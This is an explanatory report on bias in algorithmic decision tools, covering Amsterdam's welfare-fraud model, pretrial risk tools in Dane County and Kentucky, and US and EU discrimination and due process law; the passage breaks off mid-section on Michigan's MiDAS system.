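Equalising the false positive share would still have left non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong at a disadvantage. The false positive share, which the city used, is the number of false positives divided by the size of the whole group. The false positive rate is the same number divided by only the members who had done nothing wrong, so it equals the share divided by 1 − p. With a share of 15% in both groups, the rates would be 28% for Dutch and 37% for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong.

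### Reweighting before the pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

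The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendencies, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, data scientists reweighted the training records by nationality, much as in the benchmark experiments. They gave more weight to Western nationals whose cases deserved investigation and to non-Western nationals whose cases did not, and less weight to everyone else. The retrained model had almost the same false positive share for both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

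The city did not try to correct other disparities. Among applicants whose applications had nothing wrong, full-time parents were already more likely than non-parents to be flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Lighthouse's conclusion that reducing bias by one definition will "always" increase it by another is too strong. The proofs show that the gaps cannot all be closed while base rates differ, but a more accurate model could narrow several at once.

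The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included welfare recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age. In March 2022, it still called for an end to the project, arguing that scoring applicants was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This objection was non-comparative, so equalising errors between groups could not answer it.

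### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. (Lighthouse dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July.) The city claimed in the register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive trait and was better than staff at choosing what to investigate, but the pilot supported neither claim.

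| | Wrongly flagged more often: nationality | Wrongly flagged more often: sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

During the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than applicants without children, a comparison the city had not made. The model increased the number of investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than caseworkers' flags.

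Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others still wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The city estimated the project's cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

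The decision returned applicants to a process that the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Still, the city had good reason to stop the trial, regardless of what caused the disparities, because it had built the model to reduce needless investigations and the model had not done so.

Rotterdam took far fewer precautions with an earlier model, which it used from 2017 to 2021 to choose existing welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports obtained the training data, model and code, and found that the inputs covered people's mental health history, relationships and languages. It also found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam ran such tests and excluded many sensitive facts, but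 its pilot also produced more wrong flags for women and parents.

### Why the bias changed direction

Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% difference would then mean 88 wrongly flagged women and 72 wrongly flagged men. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag both sexes, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 20% of applicants, the same relative difference would mean 176 women and 144 men, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 11% and 9%, the city would need about 3,500 applicants of each sex.

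The applicants in the pilot also differed from the people in the training data, most of whom had deserved investigation. Lighthouse thinks this explains why the model flagged too many people, a problem the city could have fixed by raising the threshold. But a fall in base rates does not easily explain the reversal by nationality. In the example with equal false positive shares of 15%, the false positive rates were 28% and 37%. Had those rates held while both base rates fell to 10%, the model would have wrongly flagged 25% of Dutch and 34% of non-Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants fared worse in the pilot, so something else must have changed, such as the mix of applicants who did not deserve investigation.

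Caseworkers may also have mislabelled some groups more often in the past investigations, and the model could have learned from those mistakes. This cannot explain the reversal by itself, because the model was trained on the same investigations in both tests. However, the staff who decided whether a flag was right may have applied different standards in the pilot. If they accepted doubtful flags more readily for non-Dutch applicants, the records would show fewer false positives in that group. The pilot's disparities matched those the city had found among caseworkers, but this is weak evidence that staff judgments caused them.

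A randomised trial could have narrowed down these explanations. The city could have randomly assigned each application to the model or a caseworker, then had investigators check samples of both flagged and unflagged applications without knowing how each had been screened. But according to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare the two only across different periods. Lighthouse also notes that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

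### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised the use of a pretrial risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The PSA scores the risks of missing court and of a new crime from 1 to 6, and gives a separate warning for violent crime. It uses age and about eight facts about a person's charges and criminal history, but not race or sex. A second set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can reject.

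*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the PSA only if the last digit was even. The judge then either released the defendant on a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) or required cash bail. The table gives the share of defendants required to pay cash bail, calculated from the paper's counts for the first 12 months.

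| | Defendants | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 154 | 21% | 8% |
| White women | 246 | 21% | 21% |
| Non-white men | 734 | 29% | 30% |
| White men | 757 | 24% | 27% |
| Everyone | 1,891 | 25% | 26% |

The PSA had little overall effect on decisions. The gap between men and women grew from about 5 to 12 points, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. The large fall for non-white women is based on only 23 cash bail decisions, 17 without the PSA and 6 with it.

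Jail prevents new arrests, so a judge's decision can change the recorded outcome. To account for this, Imai and colleagues divided defendants into types by how they would behave under each possible decision. Some would commit a new crime whatever the judge decided, some would do so only if the judge were lenient, and the rest would not under either decision. Nobody can observe a person's type directly, because the judge makes only one decision in each case, so the researchers estimated how common each type was. They then examined whether the judge treated people of the same type alike. By this standard, the PSA seemed to have little effect on racial differences. The researchers also concluded that its recommendations might be too harsh unless a new crime was considered much worse than an unnecessarily strict decision.

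These racial comparisons are much less certain than the overall result. Among men, the gap in cash bail between non-white and white defendants was 4.5 points without the PSA and 3.3 points with it. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a reduction of about 10 points to an increase of about 8, so the lack of a significant effect is compatible with either a large improvement or serious harm.

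Testing whether a tool affects two groups differently takes more data than testing whether it has any effect. With two groups of equal size, the estimated difference between the tool's effects on them has twice the standard error of the estimated overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the racial gap among men, the Dane County trial would have needed about 10,000 men, nearly seven times as many as in its first year's data.

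In the final report on the full trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that judges moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58% without the PSA to 45% with it. But overall, 28% of defendants with the PSA had new criminal activity before their cases ended, compared with 27% of those without it. The researchers also found no significant effects on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

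Danser and colleagues suspect that the PSA poorly separated high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. They also estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a much better score could prevent little crime by helping judges set bail. Benchmarks can detect weak predictions, but they don't measure how much the decisions based on those predictions affect behaviour.

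Judges also often rejected the advice, going against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial. Some of these decisions may have been sensible, because judges had information that the tool lacked, including a police account of the incident. In another setting, however, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) estimates that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

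### A new recommendation in Kentucky

Kentucky provides a much larger dataset, although nobody randomised the cases. Its judges already had access to each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when a new law added a recommendation based on that level. The level came from a 12-question checklist, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and an earlier violent conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court employee gave the judge the level by phone, and the judge set bail within minutes.

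The law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. About 90% of defendants fell into these categories, but judges had been releasing only about a third of them without money bail. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to estimate the law's effect in two ways. The first compared the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Relative to the high-risk group, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a starting rate of 31%. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law, and Albright had less than three months of pre-law data to check this.

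The other method compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between risk scores of 13 and 14. Before the law, crossing from high to moderate risk raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points. Afterwards, it raised that chance by 12.7 percentage points. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the rate for defendants just above the cut-off. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law required them to take the levels into account. After allowing for this, Albright attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation itself.

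Albright suggests that the recommendation let judges share the blame for a release with the legislature. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's mistake is visible, but nobody can see whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. After the law, release without money bail also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, although judges could already tell that these defendants were low risk. This supports Albright's explanation but does not measure judges' motives directly.

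An earlier version of the paper (Albright, 2024) also compared effects by race, which the 2025 version omits. The law increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, a statistically significant difference. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, both races had similar chances of such a release before the law, but white defendants' chances were about 10 points higher afterwards. Across all defendants, the racial gap after the law was 9.3 points, compared with the 3.3 points that differences in risk levels would have produced if judges had always followed the recommendation.

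Most of this disparity came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A hypothetical example with two judges shows how this can create a gap.

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
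| Judge B | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Total | 74 of 140 (53%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |

Each judge releases both races at the same rate, yet the overall rates differ by 10 percentage points. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the estimated racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. It is unclear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. That relationship also lost significance after Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so local politics or court practices may matter more than the defendants' race.

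Black defendants in Kentucky could complain that the law helped them less than white defendants, even though it also increased their own chances of release. An audit of the checklist would have missed this disparity because people with the same score received the same recommendation. Training judges not to treat races differently might not remove the disparity if the main problem is that judges in some counties are stricter with everyone.

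The law's effects also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports research by the law professor Megan Stevenson showing that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016, as judges returned to their old habits. A one-year trial would have missed most of this decline. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider evidence and finds that such tools have changed judges' bail decisions and sentences only modestly, if at all.

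## Discrimination law and the metrics

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim. In a disparate treatment claim, the plaintiff argues that someone treated people differently because of a protected trait. In a disparate impact claim, the plaintiff argues that a neutral rule burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent in a disparate impact claim. Group metrics matter most in these claims because the plaintiff starts by showing a gap between groups.

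Such claims depend on particular statutes, including those on jobs and housing. The Constitution's equal protection clause does not support them, because the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a violation requires a discriminatory purpose. Black defendants in Broward County therefore could not have won an equal protection case with their false positive rates alone.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

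The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. Black applicants met these requirements less often, and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance. In 1991 Congress wrote a three-step test for disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

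1. The plaintiff proves a disparity. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), this means showing a significant impact on a protected group, identifying the practice at issue and showing that the practice caused the impact. A gap in overall hiring is not enough if the plaintiff cannot link it to the model.
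2. The employer can justify the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. For a model, this usually means evidence that people with higher scores do the job better.
3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with a smaller disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

Calibration within groups can help the employer at the second step, but only if the model predicts job performance. A model trained to predict which applicants recruiters called back could be calibrated in every group without predicting who would do the job well.

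Age claims are easier for employers to defend against. An employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that the employer does not have to rule out less discriminatory alternatives.

If the plaintiff wins, the court has found that one employer's use of a practice caused an unjustified disparity among its own applicants. The finding does not prove that anyone intended to discriminate or that the model's error rates differ between groups. Another employer might use the same model lawfully for a different job. An employer may win because the model predicts performance well or because the plaintiff lacked the data to prove a disparity.

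### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, federal agencies set out a rule of thumb for identifying adverse impact in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often.

| | Tool A: group 1 | Tool A: group 2 | Tool B: group 1 | Tool B: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
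| Applicants selected | 40 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 38 of 50 (76%) | 14 of 35 (40%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 2 of 50 (4%) | 20 of 65 (31%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 65 (0%) |
| Ratio of selection rates | | 34/40 = 85% | | 35/50 = 70% |

The rule is a loose form of demographic parity, so it ignores who was qualified. Tool A therefore passes even though qualified applicants from group 2 are about half as likely to be selected as qualified applicants from group 1, and Tool B fails even though it makes no mistakes.

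The result also depends on whether we compare acceptance rates or rejection rates. If an employer accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 92% and the employer passes, yet it rejects the second group five times as often. The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. Hiring 5 of 10 people from one group and 3 of 10 from another gives a ratio of 60%, but chance could easily explain the gap. With 10,000 applicants in each group, hiring 50% and 42% gives a passing ratio of 84%, but chance would almost never produce that gap. The guidelines allow for both problems, and courts also use tests of statistical significance.

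Failing the rule therefore does not prove unlawful discrimination, and an employer that passes can still be sued. The employer using Tool B would have a strong defence at the second step. The rule applies only to employment, and Narla notes that US credit law never adopted it.

### Separate thresholds as disparate treatment

The owner of Tool A could select more of the qualified people in group 2 by lowering that group's threshold, as in the benchmark experiments. This is probably illegal in US hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores" on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a score that screens applicants closely resembles a test. A public agency that set thresholds by race would also need an exceptionally strong justification under the equal protection clause.

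Opponents of separate thresholds argue that such thresholds give two people with the same score different results because of their race or sex. Such treatment can be unlawful even when it is based on accurate group statistics. Los Angeles once made female employees pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but ruled the practice unlawful, because Title VII protects individuals and many women do not live longer than the average man.

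Supporters of group-specific thresholds reply that a single threshold can also treat people unequally. COMPAS scores overstated women's risk compared with men's, so one threshold for both sexes was stricter for women than for men with the same risk. Hellman argues that the law does not always forbid using race to make predictions more accurate. This argument is stronger for correcting a miscalibrated score than for equalising error rates, which often means treating people with the same risk differently.

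Removing a disparity after the results are known is especially risky. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The city feared a disparate impact suit, but in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment. To justify discarding them, the city needed strong evidence that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact. The majority added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to all races.

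### Searching for a less discriminatory model

*Ricci*'s distinction between designing a test and changing its results supports a proposed solution to the conflict. A developer trains many models, keeps those that are about equally accurate, and chooses the one with the smallest disparity. The developer uses group data to compare the models, but the chosen model doesn't take race as an input and applies the same threshold to everyone. Emily Black and colleagues, in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), argue that companies in areas such as lending and hiring should have a duty to search for such models.

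The proposal is plausible because equally accurate models can make different decisions. Cooper and colleagues used the same method to train 100 models on the COMPAS data, and the models split almost evenly on some defendants. But some apparent improvements will be due to chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and a test measures each gap with an independent error of about 3 points. The smallest measured gap would be only 2 or 3 points. Developers therefore need to check the model they choose on new records.

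Developers also have to choose which disparity to reduce and how much accuracy a company can be expected to give up. Legal analysis usually starts with selection rates, but a model with a smaller gap in selection rates may have a larger gap in false positive rates. Critics can still object that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is a race-conscious decision, and *Ricci* did not involve a machine learning model. But searching for a model with a smaller disparity is much easier to defend than setting separate thresholds for each group, because no applicant's result depends on a rule that applies only to their group.

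### Federal policy since April 2025

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025) made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, review pending ones and begin repealing the related rules for recipients of federal money. The order claims that this liability "all but requires" employers to engage in racial balancing, and employers may well feel that pressure. But the order overstates the law when it describes a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, because plaintiffs must link the disparity to a practice and employers can justify the practice.

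An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies have since changed their own rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the version in effect since July 21, 2026 states that the Act does not provide for this test. Under the regulation, a neutral criterion that acts as a proxy for race is now unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people by race.

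Courts need not accept the CFPB's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed a second lawsuit on October 29. NCLC's lawyers represent the plaintiffs. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, but the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them.

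In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's) reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. Under the opinion, as the legal publisher Mondaq describes it, selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and employers would be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". That would protect almost any model with some connection to the job. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined and ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of claim.

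The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. The government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its hiring rules on July 31, which has limited effect on private employers, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC projected in its agenda that it would make a final decision on rescinding its part of the guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rescission would remove the EEOC's four-fifths rule but not the three-step test in Title VII. Applicants could still sue, though with less help from the agency.

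### State and city rules

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. NCLC reports that Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May, and that New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut's SB 5, effective October 1, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to look for grounds on which federal law might override state rules on disparate impact.

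New York City comes closest to requiring a particular metric. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit and publish ratios of selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require a comparison of error rates. An employer can therefore comply even if the audit shows a large disparity, although an applicant could use that result in a lawsuit.

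### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US test of these rules for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let disparate impact claims proceed (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

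In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. One of the tools at issue compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". The judge reasoned that the applicants shared the question of whether the system disadvantages older people. At this stage the plaintiffs had to make plausible allegations but did not have to prove them. In March 2026 the judge ruled that federal age law allows disparate impact claims by job applicants, although two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, according to HR Dive (2026). In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

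On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data Workday and others handed over contained no ages. If that is right, the plaintiffs do not yet have the numbers for the first step of their age claim.

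Workday also says that applicants reported the same pattern of rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect, because the two groups of employers may have had different jobs and applicants, and people who join a lawsuit are mostly those who were rejected. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools disadvantage any group.

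### Indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination in much the same way. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage", unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives apply similar tests to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, mainly in employment. A less discriminatory alternative also matters here because it suggests that the original rule was not necessary.

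The directives do not prescribe a metric or a fixed ratio. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that let workers claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, so the women's rate was 89% of the men's. The court thought this gap did not appear large enough on its face to be evidence of discrimination, but that a smaller gap could be if it persisted for a long time.

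Accurate prediction is not a general defence to direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums if statistics supported the difference. Setting separate thresholds by sex or race would usually also be direct discrimination. EU law allows some positive action, but the court has rejected rules that give women automatic preference and accepted one that allowed employers to consider each candidate individually.

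The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for developers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must also describe how the system performs for particular groups. The Act does not require equalized odds, predictive parity or any other group metric, and it sets no maximum gap between groups.

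Developers cannot measure racial gaps without data on race, which EU privacy law generally restricts. Article 10 of the EU AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Age and sex are not classed as sensitive, so developers can use them under ordinary privacy rules.

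These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. It also proposed that the permission to use sensitive data should also cover other AI systems and the organisations that use them. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed on new dates of December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the discrimination directives, which already apply to employers that use these tools.

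## Court cases on error, explanation and appeal

Discrimination law does little for someone misjudged by a system that misjudges every group equally often. Suppose a welfare agency screens 100,000 claimants, 2% of whom cheat, with a tool that has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%. The tool flags 1,600 of the 2,000 cheats and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest claimants. Of the 6,500 people flagged, about 75% are innocent.

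If half the claimants are women and all the rates are the same for both sexes, the tool falsely accuses 2,450 women and 2,450 men. It satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Each of the 4,900 people falsely accused still has the non-comparative complaint that the state should not take anyone's income on evidence that is wrong three times out of four. In US courts, people usually bring this complaint as a due process claim.

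### Error rates in Mathews v. Eldridge

The main US test for due process comes from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that he no longer seemed disabled. He disputed this by letter, but the payments stopped. He argued that the government owed him a hearing before stopping payments, as the Court had required for welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

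The Court weighed three factors:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much other safeguards would probably help.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, that written medical reports settle most cases, and that holding a hearing for everyone first would be expensive. Eldridge could still have a hearing later and receive the missed benefits if he won. But the wait was more than a year, and Justice Brennan noted in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

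How we assess the second factor depends on which error rate we use. In the welfare example, an honest claimant has a 5% chance of being falsely accused, but 75% of accusations are false. The 75% figure matters more for deciding whether to add a hearing, because only accused people would have one.

Suppose a caseworker could review each accusation for $100, and would correctly clear 90% of the innocent people and mistakenly clear 10% of the cheats. Reviewing all 6,500 accusations would cost $650,000 and spare 4,410 innocent people, or about $147 per person. If the tool's false positive rate were only 0.1%, it would accuse 98 innocent people, and review would spare 88 of them at about $1,900 per person. Review is therefore much easier to justify when the tool is less accurate.

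The Court treated this calculation as only part of due process, and it also gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgment. But it said that the rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A person can therefore lose a due process case even when a generally accurate system has misjudged them.

The parties in *Mathews* also disagreed about which denominator to use for the reversal rate. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that officials had reversed 58.6% of the appealed reconsideration decisions. The Court replied that the overall rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding reversals at the quicker first stage of review. None of these figures is a true error rate, because a reversal may result from new evidence and a mistake that nobody appeals is never counted. If only 490 of the 4,900 innocent people in the welfare example appealed, and all of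 them won, the agency could report that it had reversed 7.5% of its accusations.

### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Houston

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS at his sentencing. Prosecutors said that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited this rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when refusing probation. His sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

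Loomis argued that he could not check a score whose formula was secret, that a score derived from group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool should not have considered his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have challenged any mistakes. Group data was acceptable as one consideration among several. Considering sex made the scores more accurate for both men and women, and Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim.

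The court's answer on secrecy is its least convincing. A defendant who checked the 21 answers could discover that the report listed too many arrests, but not that the formula gave arrests too much weight. A defence expert testified that judges did not know which state's population the tool compared defendants with.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must also warn them that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.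 The court cited the error rates ProPublica reported as one reason for concern.

These limits are hard to enforce. A score that influences sentences at all must be the deciding factor in some cases, but a judge can usually list other factors that support the result. The judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. Judges also can't tell from a general warning about bias how much to discount a particular score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

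In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas was stricter about secrecy. From 2011 to 2015, the district rated teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated from their students' test results. SAS compared the students' progress with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The district considered teachers who scored below −2 ineffective, and it aimed to have no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective.

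This cutoff would produce some false alarms even if SAS made no mistakes. If 4,000 teachers were all exactly average, about 90 of them would score below −2 by chance.

Teachers had no way to check their scores. SAS kept the formula secret, the district did not audit the results, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them even with far more access than a teacher would have. The district also said it would not promptly correct an individual score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

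The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after a laboratory had destroyed their samples. The appeals court in that case held that due process entitled them to test the evidence themselves. Smith ruled that the teachers' procedural due process claim could go to trial. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but a public agency could not use them to justify violating its employees' rights.

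Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores were too volatile and biased to be a rational basis for dismissal. He wrote that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". For the claim that survived, an "accurate" score meant only one that SAS had calculated correctly from the right data. The ruling therefore supported a right to check the calculation without requiring that the score measure good teaching.

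The parties settled the case later that year. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. Education Week (2017) reports that the plaintiffs had also claimed that teachers of English learners and high-achieving students risked lower scores. That claim compares groups of teachers, but discrimination law does not protect people based on which students they teach.

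### Automatic accusations in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to make all its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. According to the judge's summary in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), which was based on the plaintiffs' complaint, MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' reports and employers' records, and spread each person's income evenly over a three-month quarter.

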